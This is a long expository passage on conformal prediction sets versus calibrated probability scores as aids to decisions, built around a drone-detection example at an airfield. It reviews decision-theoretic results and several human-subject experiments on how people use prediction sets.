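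With the airfield's cut-off of 0.15, easy images give {drone} and the other two kinds both give {drone, bird, helicopter}, so someone who sees only the set cannot tell those two kinds apart. Waiting on these two kinds gives an average loss of 2.04, compared with 3.41 for alerting, so the ideal decision-maker waits, and the overall loss is 1.11. The sets are worth 0.68 per object, three-quarters as much as the probabilities.

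A set can still be more useful than a single confidence score. Suppose another object has scores of 0.48 for drone, 0.08 for bird, 0.40 for helicopter and 0.04 for balloon. The operator should wait, because the expected loss is 4.12 for alerting and 2.88 for waiting. A display of only the top label and its score would show "drone, 48%" for both this object and the ambiguous one. This object's prediction set is {drone, helicopter}, which differs from the ambiguous object's set, so an operator who had learned what usually follows each set could choose correctly in both cases.

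### Why calibrated probabilities are enough for someone with no other information

Someone who has only the model's output can do no better than choose the action with the lowest expected loss under calibrated probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, then among all objects that get the same four scores, the labels occur with exactly those frequencies. The average losses for this group are therefore 1.96 and 2.88, and the action with the lower figure is the better choice. Simeone (2026) gives the proof in the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. The proof holds for any table of losses, so one display can serve operators with different priorities.

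The argument depends on having a calibrated score for every label. "Drone, 48%" isn't enough to choose an action, even if the 48% is exactly right, because alerting is better only when the chance of a helicopter is below about 26%. The prediction set isn't enough either, because the ambiguous and helicopter-like images have the same set but require opposite actions.

Calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. If a display showed only how common each label is (63% drone, 18% bird, 16% helicopter and 3% balloon), the operator would alert every time, so the display's value as a signal would be zero.

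Hullman and colleagues point out that there is little reason to involve an operator who knows nothing that the model doesn't, though an organisation may still want a person in charge for liability reasons. More often, people expect the operator to have private knowledge, meaning information that the model never received. Calibrated probabilities can then lead to worse decisions than the operator would make alone, because they are right on average over objects that the model can't distinguish, some of which the operator can tell apart.

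Suppose the model has only the image, but the operator also hears a noise that is five times as likely if the object is a helicopter as if it is anything else. If the noise and the image are independent given the true label, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a helicopter from 16% to 49%. The expected loss is now 5.10 for alerting and 1.76 for waiting, so an operator who relied only on the displayed scores would make the wrong choice.

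Scores give the operator numbers to update with private knowledge. A set doesn't, but the operator can easily remove labels they know are impossible. If the flight schedule shows that no helicopter can be in the area, the operator can remove it from {drone, bird, helicopter} and alert, since the loss with the remaining labels is at most 1. Private knowledge also undermines the coverage figure, because 90% coverage isn't guaranteed among objects that sound like a helicopter.

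Ideally the display would take the operator's knowledge into account. Hullman and colleagues describe a predictor whose probabilities are right even within a group of cases that share both the same model prediction and the same human prediction. Building one requires records of what operators thought before they saw the model's output.

### Strategies for using a set

There is no single correct way to use a prediction set to minimise average loss, so Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies people might follow. An operator might form a judgment and then check it against the set, as some participants in labelling experiments reported doing. In Hullman and colleagues' formal version, the operator starts from how common each label is, gives the labels in the set a total chance of 90% and the others 10%, and keeps the proportions within each group unchanged.

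An operator who treats the set {drone, bird, helicopter} as only ruling out balloons gets 58% for drone and 15% for helicopter, and so alerts. Among objects that actually produce this set, 34% are drones and 30.5% are helicopters, so waiting is better. The operator has missed that a long set is also evidence against an easily identified drone, because most drones at this airfield produce the set {drone}. An operator who reads every set this way alerts for every object, so the sets are worth nothing to them.

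Another strategy is to examine only the labels in the set. This could save a lot of effort when there are a thousand labels and each takes time to check, but the operator at the airfield, who has four labels, would save little. Hullman and colleagues connect this strategy to theories of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the mental effort of getting it. Clinicians use sets in a related way when they rule dangerous conditions in or out.

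An operator could also treat every label in the set as equally likely. With three labels, each has a one in three chance, so the expected loss is 3.67 for alerting and 2 for waiting, and the operator waits. This happens to match the best use of the set in the three-image example, but the probabilities depend on how the designer divided up the labels. If the model listed gulls and crows separately and both were in the set, the chance of a drone would fall from 33% to 25% for the same image.

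The most cautious strategy is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the labels in the set. With {drone, bird, helicopter}, the worst-case loss is 10 for alerting and 6 for waiting, so the operator waits. With {drone}, the loss is 0 for alerting and 6 for waiting, so the operator alerts.

| Strategy | Choice for {drone, bird, helicopter} | Average cost over all objects |
|---|---|---|
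| Act on all four probabilities | Depends on the image | 0.88 |
| Act on known frequencies for each set | Wait | 1.11 |
| Spread belief evenly | Wait | 1.11 |
| Guard against the worst case | Wait | 1.11 |
| Verify using how common labels are | Alert | 1.79 |
| Ignore the display | Alert | 1.79 |

The worst-case rule did well here partly because helicopters are common among the objects with long sets. It ignores differences in probability within the set. If an object scored 0.80 for drone and 0.16 for helicopter, the rule would still lead the operator to wait, at an average loss of 4.80 instead of 1.64.

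The benchmark also shows that someone who knew exactly how images relate to labels would learn nothing from a set. Sets can therefore help only people whose knowledge of that relationship is incomplete, which presumably includes all real operators.

### When the scores mislead and the set does not

So far, the scores have equalled the true chances. Suppose instead that, for objects like the ambiguous one, the true chances are 0.38 for drone, 0.22 for bird, 0.35 for helicopter and 0.05 for balloon. The expected loss is then 3.77 for alerting and 2.28 for waiting. An operator who trusts the scores will still alert, and will lose on average 1.49 more per object than one who waits to guard against the worst case in the prediction set.

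Smaller errors in the scores can also mislead. If the errors run in the same direction, the best action changes once the true chance of a helicopter passes about 23%, compared with the displayed 16%. Below that point, the worst-case operator loses, by up to 0.92 per object if the scores are exactly right.

But the set came from the same scores, and it led to the right answer by a narrow margin. Helicopter scored 0.16, and the threshold for inclusion was 0.15. If it had scored 0.14, the set would have been {drone, bird}, the worst case would have been 1 for alerting and 6 for waiting, and the operator would have alerted. When an operator acts on a set, a small difference in scores can therefore reverse the decision.

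### Why sets suit risk-averse decision-makers

A prediction set can be as good as full probabilities for a decision-maker who wants a cost limit that holds with high probability, rather than a low average cost. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. For each object, the decision-maker chooses an action and states a limit on what it will cost. The limits must hold for at least 90% of objects, and the aim is to make them as low as possible on average. In finance, such a limit is called value at risk.

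When the true label is in the prediction set, the loss from an action cannot exceed the largest loss that action would have for any label in the set. If the sets have 90% coverage, the worst-case rule therefore gives limits on loss that hold at least 90% of the time. In the airfield example, the limit is 6 for {drone, bird, helicopter} and 0 for {drone}.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that the worst-case rule is the best policy for this person if the accepted error rate α is below 50%, the sets have marginal coverage, and the person knows nothing about the label except the set. "Best" means that no other rule does better in the least favourable world consistent with that coverage. An operator who looks at the image, or who knows that helicopters are rare, doesn't meet the last condition.

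The main theorem shows that even someone who knows the full probabilities can achieve the best possible limits by applying the worst-case rule to a suitable prediction set, so reducing the probabilities to that set loses nothing for this goal.

However, the set has to be designed around the table of costs. Simeone's short proof for a single object shows what such a set looks like. It starts with the action that has the lowest limit on cost at the chosen error rate, and the set contains every label for which that action's cost stays within the limit. The set has the required coverage by construction, and the action's highest cost across the labels in the set is the limit.

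For the ambiguous object with α = 0.2, alerting has an 84% chance of a loss of at most 1. This meets the required 80%, so its limit is 1. Waiting has a limit of 6, so the best action is to alert, and the set is {drone, bird, balloon}. It includes the balloon, which has a 5% chance, but not the helicopter, which has 16%. With α = 0.1, the required chance rises to 90%, so 84% is no longer enough to give alerting a limit of 1. The operator should then wait, and the set contains all four labels.

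A set like {drone, bird, balloon} works well as an instruction to alert with a stated limit, but it would badly mislead an operator who read it as a list of what the object might be. The theorem therefore supports using sets to link a model to a decision rule, but gives much less support for showing people ordinary sets and leaving them to choose.

Kiyani and colleagues offer a practical method called Risk-Averse Calibration, which builds cost-based sets from a model's scores and uses calibration data to ensure marginal coverage. It aims for more coverage on objects where extra coverage raises the limits least, and less on others. The limits are near the best possible only if the scores are close to the true probabilities.

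One test of Risk-Averse Calibration used chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing). Acting on calibrated scores gave the best average result, as the theory predicts, but it meant taking no action in more than 60% of the COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this share to under 10% and lowered the average result by less than 5%.

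The values assigned to each action weaken this argument for sets. Taking no action was worth 10 for a normal X-ray and 0 for COVID-19, while additional testing was worth 4 and 8. If these are the only two possibilities, taking no action has the higher average value whenever the chance of a normal X-ray is above 57%. If a hospital considers that reckless, the values don't reflect its priorities. If the losses from untreated disease were ten times as large, taking no action would be best only above 94%. More realistic values could therefore have provided part of the caution that the sets did, with the operator still acting on probabilities.

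### Losses outside the set

A well-known weakness of value at risk is that it does not depend on how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes are. In the example with α = 0.2, the operator alerts because the loss stays within 1 often enough. The operator would still alert if the loss from jamming a helicopter were 1,000 instead of 10.

Wang and Dobriban (2026) address this in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* by returning to average loss. They ask how high the average loss of an action could be if the only thing known is that the set contains the true label with probability 1 − α. The worst possibility puts a probability of 1 − α on the costliest label in the set and α on the costliest label outside it, unless the costliest label of all is already inside. This gives

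worst average loss = I + α × max(O − I, 0)

where I is the highest cost inside the set and O the highest cost outside. The best policy picks the action for which this figure is lowest. With α = 0, it is the same as the worst-case rule.

For the set {drone} with α = 0.1, alerting has a loss of 0 if the object is a drone and up to 10 if it is not, so its worst average loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Waiting has a loss of 6, so the operator alerts. If jamming a helicopter had a loss of 100, the worst average loss for alerting would be 10 and the operator would wait. Under the plain worst-case rule, the operator would still alert, because "helicopter" is not in the set.

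The formula also helps a designer choose the coverage target. With a helicopter cost of 100, an operator who follows this policy would wait even when the set is {drone}, so the system could never trigger an alert. If the error rate is below 6%, alerting on {drone} is again the better choice. The target should therefore be set by the costs of the decision rather than by the customary 90% or 95%.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test. With the original losses, their policy and the worst-case rule made nearly the same decisions from the same ordinary sets. When they multiplied the largest losses by ten, Risk-Averse Calibration got much worse as α increased, while their method remained stable and almost eliminated critical mistakes. Their method's average loss was close to that of acting on calibrated scores. The pattern was similar in a simplified driving task, where the worst-case rule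 began to do worse than theirs at an error rate of about 3%.

The theory assumes that coverage holds for each input, but the sets used in practice had only marginal coverage. Single-label sets can then be wrong more often than α, as earlier examples showed, so the penalty for labels outside the set may be too small when an operator is most confident.

### Guarantees for each action

A guarantee that holds on average can also hide a high failure rate for one action. Suppose the operator alerts for 200 objects out of 1,000 and waits for 800, and the stated loss limits fail for 60 of the alerts and 40 of the waits. The limits hold for 90% of all decisions but only 70% of alerts. An operator deciding whether to start jamming would want to know the 70% figure.

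*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the limits to hold at the chosen rate for each action separately. This is harder than calibrating by day and night, because the groups depend on the sets. Changing the sets changes which objects trigger an alert, which changes the coverage among alerts. The method sets a separate threshold for each action and corrects for this dependence. On two real data sets, it brought the miss rate for each action much closer to the target, and the decision results remained competitive.

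The stricter guarantee slightly weakens the theoretical case for sets. The best sets that meet it always lead to a policy that is safe for each action, but there may be a better safe policy that no such sets would produce. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor elsewhere. A policy not derived from sets could reserve that action for those cases, while the set-based rule may have to use a default action for some of them.

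All of this assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome being predicted. That is true when an operator decides whether to raise an alert about an object that may be a bird or a drone, but not when a doctor chooses a treatment, because the treatment changes how the patient fares. For decisions like the doctor's, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each possible action its own set of outcomes. The decision-maker then picks the action whose worst outcome in its set is least bad.

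Even if each of these sets has 90% coverage, coverage for the chosen action can be lower. A set that wrongly leaves out a bad outcome makes its action look safe, so the rule tends to choose the action whose set is wrong. With two actions, coverage for the chosen one could fall to 80%. Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the action the rule chooses, and they proved that this is the condition that justifies the worst-case rule. Their method needs records of past actions and outcomes, and the probability each action had of being taken. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, it kept its coverage and led to better decisions than existing methods.

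### What the length of a set measures

If shorter sets mean less uncertainty, a designer could judge a new sensor by how much it shortens them. Zhang and Bates (2026) examine this idea in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*. They define a loss for a set as

loss = number of labels + (1/λ if the set misses the true label)

and show that the best set contains every label with a probability of at least λ. This is the plain-score set with a cut-off of λ. The airfield's cut-off of 0.15 is therefore ideal for someone who would accept about 6.7 extra labels to avoid one miss.

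That trade-off weights all misses equally, so leaving out a helicopter counts the same as leaving out a balloon. For the operator, the two misses have very different consequences. The operator's decision problem therefore differs from the one for which an ordinary set is optimal.

Within that problem, the reduction in average set size is a reasonable measure of information. Zhang and Bates proved that, apart from errors due to the model and the calibration sample, it lies between two measures of how much the new data reduce the lowest achievable loss. They also found that Shannon information, the standard measure in communication theory, is the average of such measures over all values of λ from 0 to 1. Set size depends mainly on values near one cut-off, so it can rank data sources differently from Shannon information.

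Suppose a thermal camera removes one label from the ambiguous object's set. If it removes "bird", the worst-case loss is still 10 for alerting and 6 for waiting, so the operator still waits. If it removes "helicopter", the operator alerts. Removing either label shrinks the set equally, but only removing "helicopter" changes the decision.

The length of a set also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. An image may be ambiguous, or the model may have seen too few like it. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* that the model's lack of knowledge is related to the difference in length between ordinary split sets and sets from the older method that retrains the model for every candidate label. An operator could use this difference when deciding whether to collect more information, but measuring it takes far more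 computing than producing a single set.

### Whether to show a set, probabilities or both

The basic objection to sets is that they discard information. A set is computed from the four scores and the threshold, and nobody can recover the scores from the set alone. For an ideal decision-maker with calibrated probabilities, a set therefore adds nothing, and replacing the probabilities with it cannot improve their decisions and may worsen them.

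Defenders of sets can answer that operators rarely have calibrated probabilities for every label. According to Hullman and colleagues, the amount of data needed to guarantee full calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels. A set with marginal coverage needs about 1,000 cases, however many labels there are. The threshold for including a label in the set also reflects how badly the true label fitted in past cases, which raw scores do not.

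This reply is strongest when there are many labels and little data, and weaker at an airfield with four labels, where a designer can check the scores fairly easily. Designers can also aim for decision calibration, which requires the scores to be reliable only for the decisions that people will base on them. Kiyani and colleagues used a version of it to calibrate the scores in their X-ray test. If the data shift, both the coverage guarantee and the calibration can fail.

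Some possible benefits of sets don't appear in these calculations. Hullman and colleagues suggest that a list of concrete possibilities may encourage people to think more broadly. For example, someone who treats "drone, 48%" as "drone" might seriously consider "helicopter" if it appears in a list. An ideal decision-maker wouldn't need this reminder, so only experiments with people can show how much it helps.

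In theory, showing both is at least as good as showing either alone, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore whatever is not useful. Showing both also lets the operator see when a decision depends on trusting the scores. For the ambiguous object, an alert is the better choice if the scores are right, but waiting has the better worst case across the set. If there is time, the operator's best response may be to take a second look. A second look that identified the object for certain would let the operator avoid every loss in the table. It would be worth up to 1.96 if the scores are right and up to 2.28 with the other chances given above, so the operator can decide to look again without knowing which are correct.

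This argument leaves out the time and attention that a fuller display takes. An operator with two seconds to decide may do better with a short list alone than with a list, four numbers and a coverage figure.

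## Experiments comparing prediction sets with scores, fixed lists and no aid

Prediction sets might help people because people overlook alternatives and misread numbers, although an ideal decision-maker with calibrated probabilities would gain nothing from them. Three research groups have tested whether sets help members of the public, who could choose any label, including one outside the set.

### More trust but no gain in accuracy

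Babbar, Bhatt and Weller ran the earliest of these experiments in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022). They recruited 30 people online and showed them 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Half of the participants saw the model's top label without a score, and the other half saw a RAPS set with a 90% target. Everyone named the object in each photograph and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

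| Measure | Top label | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 76% |
| Usefulness of the predictions | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Confidence in own answers | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Trust in the model | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The differences in usefulness and trust were statistically significant. The equal accuracy is weak evidence that the displays work equally well, because with 15 people per group, a difference smaller than about one standard deviation between participants will usually not be statistically significant.

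The choice of images makes both findings harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included six images, a third of the total, for which the top label was wrong but the set contained the right one. For the rest, both displays contained the right label. The sets therefore always contained the right label, which should have favoured them, yet people who saw them still answered wrongly for about a quarter of the images. The selection may also explain some of the extra trust, since participants never saw a set that left out the right label.

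The wording may have added to it. Participants read that the classifier was "90% sure" the set contained the answer, which presents the average coverage across many images as the probability for that one image.

A second experiment, with 60 people and 15 images, tested shorter sets. Babbar and colleagues trained a system to hand some images over to the person without a prediction, and left such images out of the calibration set. The remaining images were easier for the model, so the threshold became stricter and the sets shrank. When the system handed over 20% of the images, the average RAPS set for the others fell from 3.75 labels to 2.36. For a photograph of a cockroach, for example, the ordinary version gave five labels (cockroach, spider, rocket, lizard and otter), and the new one gave only "cockroach".

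For 12 of the images, both the shorter and the ordinary sets contained the right label. On these images, people were right 88% of the time with the shorter sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they made mistakes with the ordinary sets, they nearly always chose another label from the set.

For the other three images, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels, and participants chose one of those labels 93% of the time. One of these images showed a forest, and its set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The second group, who saw a message that the model was unsure, did better on these images. Three images are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if people follow wrong sets this readily, most of the misses a designer accepts by choosing α will become operator errors.

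### Sets against lists of three labels

Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picked images are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the stated coverage no longer applies to those images. They drew their own test cases at random and preregistered the experiment, although they later replaced one data set and changed the statistical test.

The experiments used three tasks that need no special knowledge. Participants identified everyday objects in photographs taken from awkward angles, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing that a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as an athlete or a political party. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds to make the task harder.

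The 450 participants were split evenly across three tasks. For each task, 50 people worked without aid, 50 saw the model's top three labels and 50 saw a RAPS set. They practised on 20 examples and then labelled 100 photographs or 50 texts. The lists and sets came with a statement of their coverage, and participants saw the correct answer after each response, so they could learn how far to trust the display.

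The researchers measured how often the top-3 list missed the right label on the calibration cases and used that rate as α for the prediction sets. The list and the sets therefore had similar coverage on new cases.

| Task | Possible labels | Top label correct | Top-3 coverage | Set coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
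| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were more accurate with sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks. The next table gives the effect sizes, which are the differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants.

| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list over no aid | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Set over no aid | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
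| Set over top-3 list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All of these gains are statistically significant except the one from the top-3 list on photographs. The tests were for improvement only, which makes significance easier to reach, but the advantage of sets over lists would still be significant in a two-sided test. In the emotion task, an effect size of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% correct answers with sets and 55.4% with lists. Participants did better with sets even though the sets contained the right label slightly less often than the lists did.

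The experiment by Cresswell and colleagues is the clearest evidence that prediction sets help people more than fixed lists do. Coverage was nearly equal, so they attribute the gain to the sets being shorter on average and varying in length with the model's uncertainty. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Researchers could separate them by testing sets that still varied in length with uncertainty but averaged three labels.

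### How set length affected accuracy, time and reliance

Cresswell and colleagues sorted the test cases by the size of their conformal set and compared the three groups of participants on the same cases. Sets generally helped at every size, but they helped most when they contained only one label. All three groups did worse on cases with larger sets, including the people who saw no predictions, so cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too.

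To test the effect of set length, the researchers repeated the emotion task with 50 new people and a less carefully tuned version of RAPS. The average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. At any given length, people were about as accurate as before. The overall drop came from fewer singletons, so designers should probably look at the number of singletons as well as the average length. The researchers did not preregister this comparison or test it for significance.

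They also repeated the photograph task with a weaker model, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. The better model raised people's accuracy a great deal when they saw sets and much less when they saw top-3 lists. Coverage rose by a similar amount for both displays, from roughly 80% to 94%. But the better model produced many more sets with only one label, whereas a top-3 list always leaves the person to choose among three.

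The effect of sets on speed varied by task. Sets made people clearly faster at classifying names, with an effect size of 0.9 compared with both other displays. On photographs, people with sets had the lowest average time, but the differences could be due to chance. On emotions, people without aid were fastest. A short list can save time by narrowing the options, but reading it also takes time. People took longer on cases with larger sets, whichever display they had, and sets saved the most time when they contained only one option.

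Participants chose a label from the set about as often as the set's stated coverage would suggest.

| Task | Stated coverage | Chose from top-3 list | Chose from set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying length may help people see when to trust a set, since reliance on the top-3 lists was higher than the stated coverage. The evidence for this is weak. On new emotion cases, the lists contained the right label 94.4% of the time, so choosing from them 94% of the time was not excessive. A match between reliance and coverage also doesn't show that people rejected the right sets, because they could choose from the set 92% of the time and still reject some sets that contained the answer while accepting others that did not.

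### When the model alone did better

On two of the three tasks, emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In the emotion task, its top-label accuracy was 67.2%, eight percentage points higher than the accuracy of people who saw sets. All three groups were more accurate than the model on photographs, which they saw for a fifth of a second.

Accepting the model's top label for every Reddit comment would have beaten the average participant with a set, which limits the value of the gain over top-3 lists. Participants could not do this because, when a set had several labels, the screen showed them in a fixed order and the top label looked like the rest. A display that marked the top label or gave each label's score might have let participants keep more of the model's accuracy.

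The effect of prediction sets varied by kind of object. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and its sets tended to make people less accurate on these than they were without help. On backpacks, books and candles, people with sets did better than either people or the model alone. An operator could therefore become less accurate on the kinds of object that the model recognises poorly, even if average accuracy rises.

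None of the groups saw a confidence score, so the experiment cannot show whether sets are better than scores. A score might match the large gain from singletons, since "drone, 97%" gives an operator much the same information as {drone}. Sets and scores differ more on ambiguous cases, where Cresswell and colleagues found a smaller benefit from sets.

### A thousand labels and corrupted photographs

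Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared four displays in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They recruited 600 people in the United States, 150 for each display, and analysed responses from 599. One group saw no predictions, a second saw the top label with its softmax score, and a third saw the top ten labels with their softmax scores. The fourth saw a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target, which listed the labels in order of the model's confidence but without scores.

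Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet and earned $0.25 for every correct answer, on top of a fixed $4. The task was harder than the others because any of 1,000 labels could be right. Participants could search for labels, browse them by category, and view an example image for each one.

Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary and 12 were corrupted. Zhang and colleagues had tried 15 kinds of digital corruption on the model and used the five that reduced its accuracy most: snow, frost and three kinds of blur, all at full strength. They also divided the images into easy and hard, and then divided each of these groups by whether the prediction sets were shorter or longer. The table describes the 80 images they chose, ten in each group.

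| Images | Average set size | Top label correct | Top ten contain true label | Set contains true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, shorter sets | 2.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, easy, longer sets | 19.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Ordinary, hard, longer sets | 51.5 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted, easy, shorter sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
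| Corrupted, easy, longer sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 10% | 20% | 90% |

An image counted as easy if the model gave the true label a softmax score of at least about 0.49. This definition depends on the true label, so an operator could not use it to decide which display to consult. It also explains why the top label was right for every easy image.

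The sets were much longer than those in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues. If participants saw equal numbers of images from each ordinary group and from each corrupted group, as the balanced design implies, their sets averaged about 34 labels. In the full pool of 25,000 ordinary test images, more than half of the sets had at most one label. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the single-label sets that helped people most in the other trial.

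### Where the scored displays did better

All three kinds of prediction helped people considerably, and overall accuracy differed little between them.

| Display | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 53% | 38% | 41% |
| Top label with score | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| Top ten with scores | 76% | 59% | 64% |
| Prediction set | 73% | 63% | 66% |

The model's top label was correct for 73% of the ordinary images and 52% of the corrupted ones. People who saw predictions therefore matched or slightly beat the model on ordinary images and clearly beat it on corrupted ones.

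The small overall lead for sets depends on the share of corrupted images, which was 75% in this experiment. With these rounded figures, sets would do better than the top-ten display only if more than about 43% of the images were corrupted, and better than the single label only if more than about 20% were. On this evidence, an operator whose images mostly resemble the calibration data would do slightly better with the scored lists.

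People did worse with sets when the model was right and the image was easy. On easy corrupted images, they gave the correct label 90% of the time with the top label, 86% with the top ten and 80% with a set, even though all three displays always included the right answer. The extra labels gave people more chances to choose wrongly. The scores may also have helped, since people did better with the top-ten list than with sets even where the sets were shorter.

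On hard ordinary images, the effect of prediction sets varied with their length. When the sets averaged eight labels, accuracy was 74% with sets, 65% with the top ten labels and 56% with the top label alone, though the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. When the sets averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy with sets fell to 53%. Zhang and colleagues think long sets demand more mental effort, so people settle for a label that looks good enough. The experiment did not measure effort, and the images with longer sets were also harder for the model, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

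### Hard corrupted images

Sets had their largest advantage over scores on hard corrupted images, where the scored displays rarely contained the right label.

| Display | Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | Longer sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 24% | 52% |
| Top label with score | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten with scores | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

People in the group with shorter sets were nearly twice as accurate with sets as without predictions. The sets contained the right label for nine of the ten images, but people still failed to find it about half the time.

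In the group with longer sets, people were as accurate without any predictions as with the sets. The sets beat the scored displays only because those displays lowered accuracy. The top-ten list contained the right label for two of the ten images and reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points compared with no aid. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold predictions for images like these. To do so, the system would first have to recognise such images without knowing the true label.

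Each group had only ten images, so a few unusual ones could change the results. People who saw no predictions found the images with longer sets much easier than those with shorter sets, although they were harder for the model. This suggests the particular photographs affected the results as well as the length of the sets.

The experiment also did not test what happens when coverage falls below its target. Across all images with the five kinds of corruption, the sets contained the true label about 80% of the time, ranging from 72% for one kind of blur to 91% for another. But they contained it for 38 of the 40 corrupted images that participants could see, which matches the 95% target. An operator who met such images at random would see about four times as many misses as the participants did. The four-point advantage of sets on corrupted images might not hold at that miss rate.

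Jessica Hullman, who worked on the study, acknowledges this limitation in a blog post, *conformal prediction and people* (2024). She writes that the team would have needed to pick images very selectively to make the sets fail as badly as the top label did. She thinks the results apply mainly where designers choose conformal prediction because they expect it to degrade more gracefully than other displays, and she doubts that designers can often know this in advance.

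### How people used the displays

People shown longer lists were less likely to look elsewhere for answers. On ordinary images, 95% of participants with the top-ten list and 90% of those with prediction sets chose all their answers from the display, compared with 39% of those who saw only the top label. On corrupted images, the figures were 25% with the top-ten list, 48% with prediction sets and 3% with the top label. Participants who saw only the top label were also the most likely to report browsing the label categories for a better answer.

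This reliance makes sense if the set nearly always contains the right label, as it did here. It would lead to more mistakes if coverage dropped, because the right label would be missing more often and many people would not look outside the set. The forest photograph in the trial by Babbar and colleagues is an example.

Zhang and colleagues measured the size of people's errors by counting the steps between the chosen label and the true one in a hierarchy of categories. Mistaking one breed of dog for another is a smaller error by this measure than mistaking a dog for a truck. On hard corrupted images, people with the longer sets chose labels an average of 3.4 steps from the true one, compared with 4.2 for people with the shorter sets. The researchers speculate that a long list may provide clues, but the difference is small and the two groups contained different images.

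Participants did not value the sets more than the other displays. When asked what they would pay to use the same display for another 16 images, they offered $1.78 on average for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top label. They had earned about $1 more with sets than with no predictions, and about $0.90 more with the other displays. Zhang and colleagues consider willingness to pay a noisy measure, but these offers do not support the idea, suggested by the trust ratings in the smaller trial, that people generally prefer sets.

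People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, studied how non-experts respond to different ways of adjusting a model's scores. People's decisions could follow the model more closely even when their reported trust in it did not change.

### What people do with confidence information

The case for showing confidence instead of a prediction set depends on people using the confidence information well. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggested answer with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The suggestions came from a script that was right for ten of the puzzles.

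The researchers called the confidence calibrated when a right suggestion had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence, and miscalibrated when the reverse was true. Eight puzzles had calibrated confidence, seven had miscalibrated confidence, and the other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by 2 points after miscalibrated advice.

Fregosi and colleagues found that people gain when the system's confidence is high in a case it gets right or low in a case it gets wrong, and gain almost nothing when the reverse holds. This does not mean that a calibrated system would help ten times as much as a miscalibrated one, because even a calibrated system is wrong in 10% of the cases it scores at 0.9, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated.

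Participants readily followed the confidence level, even though it was almost useless as a guide. Leaving out the medium-confidence puzzles, it correctly indicated whether the suggestion was right eight times and was misleading seven times. Participants were much more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion when that suggestion had high confidence, and more likely to reject a correct suggestion when it had low confidence.

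The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the calibrated and miscalibrated advice came with different puzzles, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves. The researchers also expressed confidence in words instead of numbers, because people disagree about whether a score like 75% is high or medium confidence. People might respond less strongly to a numerical score.

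A calibrated score may still be of little use if it fits badly with what the person already believes. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, a 2025 experiment with about 400 people, examined this with a card game. Participants stated how confident they were that a card was red, with help from an AI system. The system was calibrated in every group, but its confidence agreed more closely with participants' own in some groups than in others, and its usefulness varied with this agreement. This fits the theoretical point that calibrated probabilities can mislead someone who has information the model lacks.

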